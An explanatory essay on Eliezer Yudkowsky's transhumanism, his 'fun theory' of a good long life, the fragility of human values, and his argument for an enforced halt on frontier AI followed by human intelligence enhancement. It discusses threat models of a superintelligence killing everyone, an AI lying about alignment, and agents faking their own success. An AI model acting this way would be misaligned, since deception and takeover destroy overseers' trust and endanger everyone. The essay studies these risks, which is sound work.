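# Eliezer Yudkowsky's transhumanism and his case for delaying superintelligence

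## What Yudkowsky favours and what he opposes

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He thinks that superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly every kind of thinking, would destroy humanity if anyone built it with current methods. With these methods, developers train large neural networks whose inner workings they do not fully understand. He therefore wants an internationally enforced halt to the development of more powerful general AI. He is also a transhumanist, meaning he thinks it is good to use technology to extend human life, health and ability beyond their present limits, and he hopes that superintelligence will one day help people do this.

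MIRI stated both positions, which seem to contradict each other, in its *2024 Communications Strategy*. Under the heading "Shut it Down", the institute gives its objective as convincing major powers to end the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. In the document's first footnote, attached to that heading, MIRI adds that failing ever to build smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential", and that humanity should build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

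The plainest statement of Yudkowsky's position comes from MIRI's communications manager, who wrote it on the institute's behalf. Yudkowsky had expressed both parts of the position himself sixteen years earlier. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he pictured a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it any more. He added that this was one human's guess, and that he would not program it into an AI directly. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) adds the condition: "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding." He wants people first to understand alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals that its makers intend.

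### The argument for longer and smarter lives

Yudkowsky makes the moral case behind this hope in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007). He begins with two cases and says that neither is a trick question. In one, an unconscious six-year-old girl is lying on the tracks of an active railway. In the other, a 45-year-old man has an illness that will not kill him but will badly reduce his quality of life. Obviously one should save the girl and cure the man. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who agrees is probably applying a general rule that life and health are good, and death and sickness are bad.

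He then applies the rule to a 95-year-old about to die of old age and a 120-year-old starting to feel slightly sickly. Medicine cannot yet restore either of them to full vigour, but if it could, the rule would give the same answer as it gave for the girl. Someone who disagrees has to add an exception that reverses the rule after some birthday, and Yudkowsky asks which birthday and why. He treats the date of a remedy's invention in the same way. How alarming people find stretchers, penicillin, gene therapy and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) depends largely on which of them were around in their childhood, and he sees no moral weight in that.

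Yudkowsky imagines a nine-year-old boy with an IQ of 120. Lead in his surroundings or a brain disease will gradually lower it to 110 unless someone acts. His sister has an IQ of 110, and a treatment could gradually raise it to 120 "without negative side effects". Yudkowsky argues that people who would protect the boy, as most would, should also treat his sister, because either 120 is better than 110, or 110 is better than 120 and we ought to be lowering the scores of children like the boy.

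If neither age nor novelty reverses the rule, Yudkowsky sees no point at which it should stop applying. He extends it from lifespans of 150 years to 500 and then a million, and expects that minds would have to grow beyond the human range to absorb so much experience. Experiments would have to settle whether physics allows such lives. He defines transhumanism as "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound". "Simplified" in the title is nearly literal, since a rule without exceptions takes fewer bits to write down. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also links the movement to humanism, tracing its roots to rational humanism.

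The first generalisation is easier to dispute than the later steps, because several rules would tell us to save the girl. One might save her because she has not yet had a fair share of years. That reason weakens with age, but it never becomes a reason to let a 95-year-old die when a cure is available. Yudkowsky needs only the claim that more healthy life is good at every age, not that it is equally good or that the old have an equal claim on scarce treatment, so this rule is compatible with his conclusion. The IQ dilemma is weaker. A person could think that ten points matter little in either direction and still want to protect the boy because a disease is damaging his brain.

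### Finitude, harm and inequality

Critics of life extension often argue that death gives life meaning, because people with unlimited time would have no reason to choose one project over another or to treasure what they have. Yudkowsky's demand for an exact age works well against anyone who defends a natural lifespan, because if eighty years make a life more meaningful than two hundred would, it is hard to see why forty would not make it more meaningful still.

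A more careful critic would not name an age at which life should end. She could welcome each additional decade and still think that an endless life would lose its shape. The 2007 essay doesn't address this objection, but it hardly needs to, because Yudkowsky answers yes "for all X", where X is a length of healthy life, and even a life of a million years ends. He had gone further in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a manifesto that held out the prospect of growth "forever" for every human being. Nobody has lived even two centuries, so both sides are extrapolating a long way. His later "fun theory" is about what would keep such a long life from going stale.

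The worry about other people is harder to answer using the essay alone, because in each of its cases someone benefits and nobody loses. The benefit of a high IQ comes partly from being ahead of others. If the sister wins a university place because of her ten extra points, some other child does not get it, and if the treatment is expensive, rich families will buy it first. Yudkowsky does not discuss price or access in the essay.

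In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky calls differences in intelligence the most unfair in life, more unfair than differences in wealth, health or home country. As a teenager he concluded that the remedy was to give everyone more intelligence, and wrote that the strong could fulfil their duty to the weak only "by making others equally strong". As an adult he no longer thinks that anyone exists only to serve, but he does not regret having tried. *The Singularitarian Principles* similarly excludes from the movement anyone who wants superintelligence for private benefit.

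In the comments on the 2008 essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that intelligence can make people less happy. He said he would pay to avoid losing any now, but would also pay to have grown up caring less about it. Yudkowsky asked what Aaronson would give to keep his mind and live in a world where it was average, and guessed that at least half of what people dislike about being smart is being smarter than those around them. If he is right, making everyone smarter would avoid a harm that making only a few people smarter would worsen. That is a good reason to prefer universal enhancement, but these essays don't settle who would pay for it, who would go first, or what would protect people who had to wait.

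### What follows for risky technologies

Yudkowsky limits his question in ways that matter for AI. He asks whether a long healthy life is desirable if it is possible, and he stipulates that the sister's treatment has no bad side effects. His argument therefore doesn't cover a drug that would raise her IQ by ten points but had a one-in-three chance of killing her, or a machine that might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. He also assumes that the remedy works when he writes, "Can you save lives? Yes? Okay, go ahead." The passage sounds reckless, but he is arguing that a remedy's newness should not count against it.

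So a person can accept every step of the essay and still oppose building superintelligence now. The two positions are in tension, though, because people die during any delay. Someone who thinks death at 95 is natural and proper can leave many of those deaths out, but Yudkowsky's reasons for a halt have to outweigh all of them.

### From haste to delay

Yudkowsky, who now argues for delay, once wanted to reach superintelligence as soon as possible. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) describes how he opened a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names* and read that history would reach a "singularity", a point past which the world would be beyond human understanding. He decided on the spot how he would spend his life. He came to use "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In an email of 18 November 1996, he announced his first web page on the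 subject, together with an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

By 1997 he had an argument for this, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of an action *A* is

EV(*A*) = *p* × (value of *A* if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

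The last term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. Yudkowsky concluded that we should act as if life has meaning, even though we do not know what it is. Humans have failed to find out, so he argued that we should build a mind that can. He answered the objection that such a mind might wipe out humanity by saying that either this would be the right thing to do, or there is no right thing to do and the objection fails.

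Yudkowsky later found more flaws in this argument than he could count. The cancellation also works if everything is worth 100, so it does not depend on meaninglessness. A far more serious flaw was his unnoticed assumption that any mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it. His reply to the objection left out the outcome he now fears, in which the machine kills everyone and is wrong to do so. TGGP, a commenter on *My Childhood Death Spiral*, mocked the old assumption by imagining a cow that reassures itself about the superior morality of superior minds as the slaughterhouse bolt goes in. Yudkowsky called this a bad surface analogy. Another commenter, JimmyH, defended it by arguing that minds can differ in what they want, however clever they are, and that seems right.

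Molecular nanotechnology first made Yudkowsky see technology as dangerous. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he dates the "first crack" in his technophilia to 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts were assuring one another that defence against nanotechnology would be easy. He pointed out that diamond walls do not stop nuclear weapons, and realised during the debate that intelligent life could end. He still pressed ahead with AI, which he decided had to arrive before nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI, with 2005 preferable, and proposed to resist attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the regulations if they passed. He considered that certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. MIRI, founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, grew out of this plan.

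In 2000 he began to study how to give an AI a morality, which led to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He later wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008) that "Friendly AI" was a contingency plan at the time, and that he still meant to start coding as soon as the money came in. He changed direction in late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) contains the rule he wished he had followed: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." At that point he applied the rule to his own project and still intended to build an AI once he knew how; he did not call for everyone to stop until much later.

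Most of this story rests on his own retrospectives, and in one of them he warns that memory is unreliable and that he could not bear to reread his old work. But documents from the time support his account. In the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, he still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligent being would be super-ethical, and he conceded that if such beings broke humanity up for spare atoms, they might be right to do so.

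*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* takes a more critical view of the same history. It argues that some "dramatic and confident belief" about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage, and that the older beliefs proved wrong. The nanotechnology deadline is a fair example, since 2010 passed without any such weapons. This record is a reason to discount his forecasts, including the current ones. It weakens his moral argument less, because when he reversed his strategy he gave up the belief that a smarter mind must be a better one, but kept his hopes for longer and smarter lives.

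### His view of other technologies

Yudkowsky did not become a general opponent of technology, or even of haste. *Raised in Technophilia* is in large part a complaint about excessive caution. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he remembers as a reply to people who predicted famine and people who wanted to regulate nuclear power "into oblivion". As an adult he thought his childhood view of them had not been far wrong. His main evidence is an estimate that the US Food and Drug Administration's slow approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful drugs, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones.

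In the comments on that essay, a reader called wumpus pointed out that the calculation omits the quack remedies nobody tries to sell because a regulator exists. The figures can therefore be used to criticise a slow regulator, but not to show that people would be better off without one. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky still thought technophiles "more or less correct" about the damage that regulation does, but he had become more sympathetic to what their opponents said about the damage done by enthusiasm.

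He made exceptions for technologies that could end humanity altogether, first nanotechnology and later AI. When a commenter asked about other dangers, he answered that he had noticed the threat of engineered plagues after that of nanotechnology, and that neither nuclear nor robotic weapons had struck him as likely to cause extinction. MIRI's 2024 demand is similarly narrow, covering frontier AI but not reactors, drugs or gene therapy. Another reader, Emiya, objected that the historical record of needless caution comes from a time when an unsafe steam engine might kill a few dozen people, and that ordinary technology can now do great harm well short of extinction. Yudkowsky's test, as he applied it in 2008, gives little guidance about an invention that might kill millions without causing extinction.

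## What a good future would contain: fun theory

Yudkowsky's argument for very long lives works only if the extra centuries would be worth living. He took up that question between December 2008 and January 2009 in the 26 essays of LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence*. He uses "fun" to mean whatever makes a life worth living, including love, learning and hard work.

The essays respond to critics of life extension, who often say that an endless life would be endlessly boring and treat that as the end of the discussion. They also respond to George Orwell, who complained that writers cannot describe a utopia where anyone would want to live. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, Orwell wrote that the Christian heaven as usually portrayed "would attract nobody". In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary for novelists and futurists, Yudkowsky explains that people picture the moment of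 hearing the good news. A tired peasant is delighted to learn that he will never work again and that the streets are paved with gold, but he may be less delighted two months later. Yudkowsky tells writers to imagine a typical day for someone who has lived in the place for a while. He calls a future that people would actually want to live in a "eutopia".

The third opponent is the believer who argues that God permits suffering because a world without hardship would lack freedom, responsibility and self-reliance. Yudkowsky agrees that these things matter but replies that a world designed to provide them would not look like ours. In such a world, touching a hot stove might still give you a painful blister, but glancing away for two seconds would not put you in a wheelchair for life. This is a good reply to the claim that freedom and responsibility require suffering on the present scale, but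 it doesn't answer a believer who thinks that suffering serves a purpose hidden from us.

### Would we run out?

Yudkowsky begins *Complex Novelty* (2008) with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* that horrifies him. Peer, a man who lives as a computer program, has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Earlier he wrote over three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. His software changes his interests at random intervals and makes him enjoy each new one. Yudkowsky takes the passage as a picture of what happens when worthwhile activities run out, though one reader pointed out that Peer may have come to table legs by chance, and not because he had used up everything better.

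Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) treats boredom as a human value worth keeping, although Peer is perfectly happy after switching his off and someone might propose that we all do the same. Boredom is also selective. Few people tire of breathing, but anyone would tire of playing the same level of a video game until the end of time, even if the colours changed slightly each round.

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. A beginner who solves a scrambled 3×3×3 cube discovers ideas that apply far beyond it, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the others alone. The next cube is less exciting, and even a 4×4×4 cube teaches little more. He concludes that learning is fun but also uses fun up, so clever people, who learn faster, seem to have less fun ahead of them than stupid people.

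But a chimpanzee cannot understand the cube at all. Yudkowsky thinks that enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. As a mind improves, some problems become too easy for it, while others go from impossible to very hard. He judges that humans have many more ways to have fun than chimpanzees do, and expects the next step up in intelligence to bring a similar gain. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), an earlier version of the argument, he wrote that experience "seems to indicate" that the supply of fun grows exponentially as intelligence rises steadily, but admitted that he lacked the mathematics to show it. His 2008 argument needed only much slower growth. If a mind of size *N* can represent about 2^*N* problems, he argued, even a supply of fun that grew only as *N*² would be more than anyone could handle.

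Comparing apes with humans gives only weak evidence for any of these curves, because two points fit exponential growth but also fit a supply of fun that rises once and then levels off. Humans also have language and inherited knowledge, and some of their extra fun surely comes from those rather than from better brains. We are also poor judges of what chimpanzees enjoy.

There is a further gap in the argument, because how long the fun lasts depends on how fast a smarter mind gets through it. Let *F*(*n*) be the new fun that opens up at level *n* of intelligence, and *r*(*n*) the amount that a mind at that level uses up in a year. A mind that moves up a level whenever it runs out will last

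*T* = *F*(1)/*r*(1) + *F*(2)/*r*(2) + *F*(3)/*r*(3) + …

years. If both *F*(*n*) and *r*(*n*) equal *n*², each level lasts a year and the mind never runs out. If *F*(*n*) is still *n*² but the speed of learning doubles at each level, so that *r*(*n*) = 2^*n*, the whole infinite sum comes to six years. Yudkowsky accepts that smarter minds get bored faster, but he doesn't estimate how much faster. The one step we can observe is mildly encouraging here, since humans do not seem to run out of interests sooner than chimpanzees.

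He also appeals to Busy Beaver, a problem in the theory of computation about the longest time a program of a given size can run before it stops. For the four smallest sizes the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth, 47,176,870, was still a conjecture in 2008, and mathematicians proved it in 2024. No single program can compute the answer for every size, which suggests that larger programs keep doing new things that no earlier lesson covers. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and concedes that few people would find an eternity of such programs thrilling. One of his readers could not see why solving the *n*th irrelevant mathematical problem was better than carving the *n*th table leg.

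The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known opposing argument in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). His example, from a play by Karel Čapek, is Elina Makropulos, who has drunk an elixir of life and has been 42 for three centuries. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and refuses another dose. Williams thought anyone in her place would end up in much the same state. If her character stays fixed, everything that could interest a person like her will eventually have happened. If it changes enough to supply new interests, she may no longer be the person who enjoys them, or may have no reason now to want that person's life.

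Yudkowsky agrees that nobody could bear to stay at one level for ever, so his answer depends on people changing. Peer shows how badly that can go, because when he was writing operas he had no reason to look forward to making table legs. Someone who takes up group theory because the Rubik's Cube made her curious does have a reason, since the new interest grows out of the old one. That seems a good answer to Williams for any single step. Over a million years, though, she might come to share almost nothing with the person who set out, and it is hard to say what that person would be looking forward to. Williams did accept that death is usually bad for the person who dies, and objected only to living for ever.

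### Four requirements

The reader who complained about mathematical problems was right that novelty alone is not enough, and most of the Sequence is about what else a good life needs. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky extends the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. Games also take effort, so programmers would write software to play the hard parts for you. It would be simpler to make the games easier, and the easiest possible game would just display "YOU WIN" for ever. He suggests that we should want technology to remove low-quality work to make room for high-quality work.

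Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals where only the result matters. Suppose you have spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and an alien superintelligence offers you one for thirty dollars. He says you should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs any fun you might have had finding it yourself. Such goals run out once people achieve them, so they can't give a civilisation something to live for over the long run. For that, he wants activities that are good to pursue, not just to finish, like a race against real opponents who might beat you. One commenter was more relaxed, concluding that if AI takes care of everything important, people can enjoy the process and stop worrying about the goal. Chess is evidence for both views. People still love it decades after computers became unbeatable, but they mind if an opponent secretly uses one.

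Challenge would not by itself stop people from getting used to their good fortune. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky cites studies in which lottery winners were soon no happier than average. People with severed spinal cords were less happy than a control group six months after their accidents, by about 0.75 standard deviations, but had adapted better than they expected. Psychologists call this adaptation the hedonic treadmill. Yudkowsky hesitates to simply delete it from the brain, as a transhumanist might, partly because contrast with lesser events may be part of what makes an event good, and partly because the deletion sounds close to tampering with boredom. A reader replied that boredom is getting tired of the same book every day, whereas habituation is getting a new book every day and no longer being pleased.

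Yudkowsky asks instead whether life could improve fast enough to stay ahead of the treadmill. He does a deliberately silly calculation in which pleasure depends on the quantity of a chemical in the brain and grows by 10% a year. In less than 1,200 years the chemical would collapse into a black hole. A brain that recorded pleasure as a 64-bit number would run out of numbers in less than 7,500 years. His point is that no physical resource can grow by a fixed percentage for long. Even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light, its resources could grow only with the cube of time, and a commenter argued that gravity would limit the information it could store to growing with the square of time. Lives could therefore keep improving only through better kinds of experience, and Yudkowsky leaves open whether people could find these quickly enough. He also thinks people should get smarter fast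 enough to make sense of what they have lived through, but not so fast that they cannot absorb their new intelligence.

His third requirement is that people steer their own lives, and he came to it by way of the law. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he recalls that he used to see the rule that judges follow precedent as mere reverence for the past. Then he learned that it makes the law predictable, so that people can plan around it. He applies the idea to a powerful AI that forecasts that you will earn $999,750, wants you to have at least a million, and hands you $250. This looks like a tiny amount of interference. But if the AI had foreseen that you would earn nothing, it would have given you the whole million. Writing *e* for your earnings, you end up with

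max(*e*, $1,000,000),

and nothing you do below a million makes any difference. An AI that gave you a flat million at the start would leave you with *e* + $1,000,000, so each dollar you earned would be a real extra dollar. The second AI helps you far more and controls you less.

Yudkowsky's model for good help is therefore something like gravity. People know that gravity will not adapt to them, so instead of praying for it to spare their aeroplane, they learn how it works and use it. The superintelligence he pictured in 2008, which sets up better rules and then fades away, would help in this way as long as its rules were stable and simple enough to understand. One reader doubted that such rules could be simple. The reader argued that a rule against undeserved misery, for example, would take a mind to apply, so people would be living under the judgement of an alien. The reply in the thread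 was that people can predict judges, who also think in complicated ways, but this is reassuring only if the superintelligence is as easy to predict as a judge.

The last requirement concerns changes to people themselves. Yudkowsky thinks that altering minds is much more dangerous, ethically and practically, than altering bodies or surroundings. He would try changing the surroundings first, and then prefer small mental changes to large ones. For example, reliable help can weaken people, as when some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never become strong because they have no pressing reason to try. One could redesign people to prevent this, but he would rather look for a better way of helping. This is more cautious than his position in 2002, when he proposed connecting the pleasure of eating to entirely new activities and wrote that there was "no point in being too faithful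 to the human mode of existence".

### The Culture and its Minds

The utopia that science-fiction readers are most likely to bring up is the Culture, from Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years, have nearly everything they ask for and carry glands that release euphoric drugs on command. Superintelligences called Minds run the society. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the Culture falls well short of his requirements. Its citizens play very complicated games with no lasting consequences, and anyone who wants something asks a Mind for it. People don't seem to get smarter as they age, and after four centuries or so they choose to die. Williams would have expected them to make that choice, but Yudkowsky suspects that it has to do with their lack of growth.

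He thinks the biggest problem is the Minds. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch alongside four children but could have done it without them. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". Its citizens deal with this by doing good works among less advanced civilisations. But a Mind could do the same work better and faster, and eventually nobody would be left to rescue.

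Yudkowsky expected other transhumanists to accuse him of wanting to ban minds greater than human. He wanted people to grow into such minds at a pace that suits them. In the meantime, a superintelligence would improve the rules and stay out of their lives. It would at first have no subjective experience, because he thought creating a new kind of conscious being was a huge and irreversible step, and he did not want to decide for everyone else that humanity had given up its place to one. He also thought it would probably be easier to build an AI without a mind of its own than to ensure that its detailed models of people were not themselves people, though he admitted to some confusion about this. Once humans had grown up, they could decide whether to create Minds.

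This remedy depends mostly on keeping the AI out of people's lives, because a machine with no feelings that granted every wish would make people just as unnecessary as the Culture's Minds do. But Yudkowsky also wants cancer cured at once, so his machine cannot stay out of everything. It must save people's lives without winning their races for them, and much of human life, such as science, politics and raising children, falls between these cases.

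Letting people become more intelligent creates a problem too. One commenter noted that out of six billion people, someone will want to become a Mind immediately, and everyone else will then have a superior after all. Yudkowsky could ask for a limit on how fast people become smarter, but the commenter thought it an odd morality that would hold back one person's intelligence because others were not ready. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* argues that the Minds present at the Culture's founding must have locked in their own values. Yudkowsky's proposal runs a similar risk because it relies on a good initial choice of rules to make the world good, and a bad choice could be very hard to correct.

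### Whose idea of fun?

In *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012), Alicorn objected that people differ too much for any one list of laws of fun to suit everyone. Under Yudkowsky's laws, future improvements should come as pleasant surprises, but she hates surprises unless she can look up what is coming. People should also do things with their own strength and with tools they know how to build. She would like to play the flute now, without waiting centuries to learn how to make one, and she sees nothing wrong with gifts or specialisation. Obstacles that an AI could easily remove would annoy her as pointless schoolwork once did, and she would blame whoever believed in these laws and programmed an AI to enforce them.

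In reply, Will_Sawin suggested that the rules could differ from person to person even if nobody chose their own. Vladimir_Nesov answered the main objection by denying that Yudkowsky had meant the laws as instructions for an AI. He argued that the essays train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias and teach, among other things, that writing such rules by hand is a bad idea. Instead, he wrote, the designers of an AI should give it "a way of figuring out what the rules should be".

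That is a convincing answer to the charge that Yudkowsky wants to force his tastes on everyone. But it doesn't make the laws true, and if many people are like Alicorn, some of the laws are wrong about what people enjoy. A better way of choosing rules also wouldn't always find one that pleased everybody. Yudkowsky argues that a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way around it, even to people who refuse to take it. Alicorn wants the easy way to be there. They could each be happy in separate worlds, but in a shared one, one of them would have to accept a rule they dislike.

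His requirements also conflict with one another. He says that each individual's life should get better and better, and that nobody should adjust individual lives from above. Under stable rules, some people will manage their lives badly. To guarantee that their lives improved anyway, a superintelligence would have to adjust those lives from above, like the AI with the $250. At the end of *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky leaves satisfying every requirement at once as "an exercise to the reader", and adds, "At least for now."

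## Why he would wait, and what the wait is for

Nobody has worked out how to satisfy every requirement of fun theory at once, and Yudkowsky does not expect an AI to do it by accident. In *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009 just after the fun theory essays, he claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to improve them.

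He supports this by imagining minds that each lack just one human value. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without caring whether they were about anything real. A third might make real discoveries but give no weight to experience, leaving nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

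How much a future loses when one value is missing depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has six good features, each scored from 0 to 1. If its worth is the sum of the scores, losing one feature removes at most one of the six possible points, but if its worth is the product, losing one leaves nothing. Yudkowsky thinks several human values, though not all, behave like factors in a product. That is easy to believe about consciousness but harder about boredom, since plenty of people would prefer endless repeated bliss to an empty universe.

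Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that noticed it was repeating itself would stop only if it already disliked repetition. An agent with a fixed goal has reason to explore for a while, in case there is a better way to achieve it, but once searching is no longer worthwhile, it should repeat the best method it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

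He also does not insist that the future look human, and would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share. But he thinks such a galaxy would come about only if someone who valued variety worked to create it. A paperclip maximiser, his stock example of an AI with an alien goal, would make only paperclips.

### Two strawberries

Fragility explains why missing the target would be so bad, but not why developers should expect to miss it. When Yudkowsky took questions from listeners of the podcast Bankless in 2023, one suggested that AI absorbs human values from the human writing it trains on. Yudkowsky replied, in *Transcript*, that the main problem is much cruder than conveying "some complicated subtlety of human value". He said that nobody knows how to make a powerful AI put two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the world.

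"Identical" here means identical down to the cells. Making such a copy would take technology that humans do not have, and an AI clever enough to invent it would also be clever enough to kill everyone. He chose a task with almost no moral content to show that the difficulty lies in controlling what a powerful system aims at. He conceded to the listener that an AI trained to predict people probably understands something about their values, but he saw no obvious way to isolate that knowledge and use it to direct the AI's plans.

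Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would leave us the Earth if it cared about us even slightly, but he thinks slight care would be as hard to produce as complete care. He compares this to writing a computer system that is Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, since someone would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison isn't very convincing, because people often care a little about animals without anyone having designed them to care completely. One reader of the interview thought that developers might get an AI to care a little by giving it a humane character, but worried about what that AI would build next.

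Present-day chatbots usually do what people ask, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. He discounts it because he thinks they are too weak to run into the problems he expects later, and that stopping a chatbot from threatening its users only superficially resembles making a superintelligence safe. If he is right, the decisive test will come when failure is already fatal. Good behaviour today can also do little to change his mind, and critics have some reason to find this frustrating.

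Yudkowsky argues that a good future needs many things, that only a mind that aims at them will supply them, and that current methods cannot reliably aim a powerful mind at anything. He concludes that building superintelligence now would destroy the future he wanted it for.

### Would AI successors be so bad?

Some people in AI are less troubled than Yudkowsky by the idea of machines replacing us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, given that humans succeeded earlier species. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

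One could defend AI successors in more detail by asking how many of our values they would share for practical reasons. Text-generating models can get stuck repeating a word, so a working agent needs something like boredom to break the loop. An agent that fakes its own success cannot carry out long plans, so its makers have to teach it to care about real results. The agent also has to keep learning. If it spread among the stars, delays in communication would split it into many minds, which might enjoy playing together. It is much less clear whether any of them would be conscious.

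Suppose there are six such features and each has a 90% chance of appearing. If the chances are independent, all six appear with probability

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

That is far better than Yudkowsky's picture of the future, though the number deserves little weight because the features might well be correlated and six is surely too few. His point about exploration also applies. An agent that breaks out of useless loops while pursuing a goal may still fill a galaxy with copies of one thing once it reaches that goal.

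Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns everyone on Earth for fuel and then covers galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets' speeches are complex and no two are alike, but there is no audience. Variety alone would therefore not make the future good, as Yudkowsky's examples of minds missing one value also suggest.

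Yudkowsky and Soares also say that killing everyone would be a terrible wrong in itself, whatever came afterwards. This is their strongest reply to Sutton. Even if AI successors had wonderful lives, people could create such minds later without anyone dying first. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to do that eventually, and they would find a future locked into present-day human values dystopian.

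### Does fragility condemn other people?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more awkward problem in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). If a small error in an AI's values can ruin the future, then small differences between people's values might ruin it too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with happy experiences inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standards, a superintelligence that shared their values would leave a nearly worthless universe.

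Carlsmith suggests a general reason to expect this. Two people with different values can make the same choice in every ordinary case and still want very different things when they pursue those values to the limit. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, would both treat a sick child. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might empty it of anything that could suffer. If any such difference is fatal, we should each trust only ourselves with the future, and perhaps only our present selves, since a book or a love affair could change our values.

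Carlsmith makes clear that Yudkowsky does not believe this. In a passage that readers discussed in the LessWrong thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, Yudkowsky says that even a psychopath shares a moral frame with other people if he would, when fully informed, take a pill to stop being a psychopath. Carlsmith is right that nobody has shown that most people would converge on similar values after enough reflection, though it would be good if they did.

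A more promising reply in the thread is that I may want you to get what you want, even if I wouldn't want it for myself. If my values refer to yours in this way, pursuing mine to the limit doesn't override yours. One reader pointed out that even people who cared only about their own dinner could all support an AI that fed everybody. These arguments defend a future that people shape together, but not one in which a single person takes over and ignores everyone else.

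Carlsmith concludes that much of the danger depends on assuming that some person or machine will have unchecked power. People with different values live together partly because none of them can impose their own values on the rest. He still sees a problem with AI, since a superintelligence might be so much stronger than humans that they would have nothing to bargain with. But the concern about unchecked power may also apply to Yudkowsky's plan, which would make some people much more capable than everyone else.

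### A halt, then smarter people

*Why would making humans smarter help?* sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. Governments would first stop the development of more powerful AI. Scientists would then find safe ways to make people more intelligent, and many of the people with enhanced intelligence would spend years or decades on alignment. Only then would anyone build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares present augmentation as the most promising of several ideas, but they are unsure it would work.

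Yudkowsky doubts that even a long halt would be enough by itself. In a remark quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, he guesses that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible solution that would not work, and kill everyone at the end. He and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who believed they were close to making gold and could not tell that they were wrong. Chemistry could still develop after the alchemists failed, but Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be no second attempt at alignment.

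They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and know when an idea was not going to work. Einstein reached general relativity from little evidence, which they take as a sign that minds can sometimes get a hard problem right without repeated failures. But he also spent decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked, so genius alone doesn't provide the self-knowledge they want.

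Yudkowsky doesn't want to hand the alignment problem to AI. In the Bankless interview he argued that an AI willing to give an honest solution would already have to be aligned. He also argued that a lie about alignment would be much harder to catch than one about the strength of sapphire, because alignment involves human psychology, adversaries and machines much cleverer than we are.

His 2023 suggestions for making people smarter included brain scanners that would train people to notice when they were rationalising, and software copies of human brains that could be sped up or improved. He would exempt AI that works only on biology from a halt, to speed up this research. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, covers genetic changes to embryos, repeated rounds of embryo selection, gene editing in adult brains, and devices that connect brains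 to computers. He discusses the same approach with the podcaster Daniel Faggella in The Trajectory's interview *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

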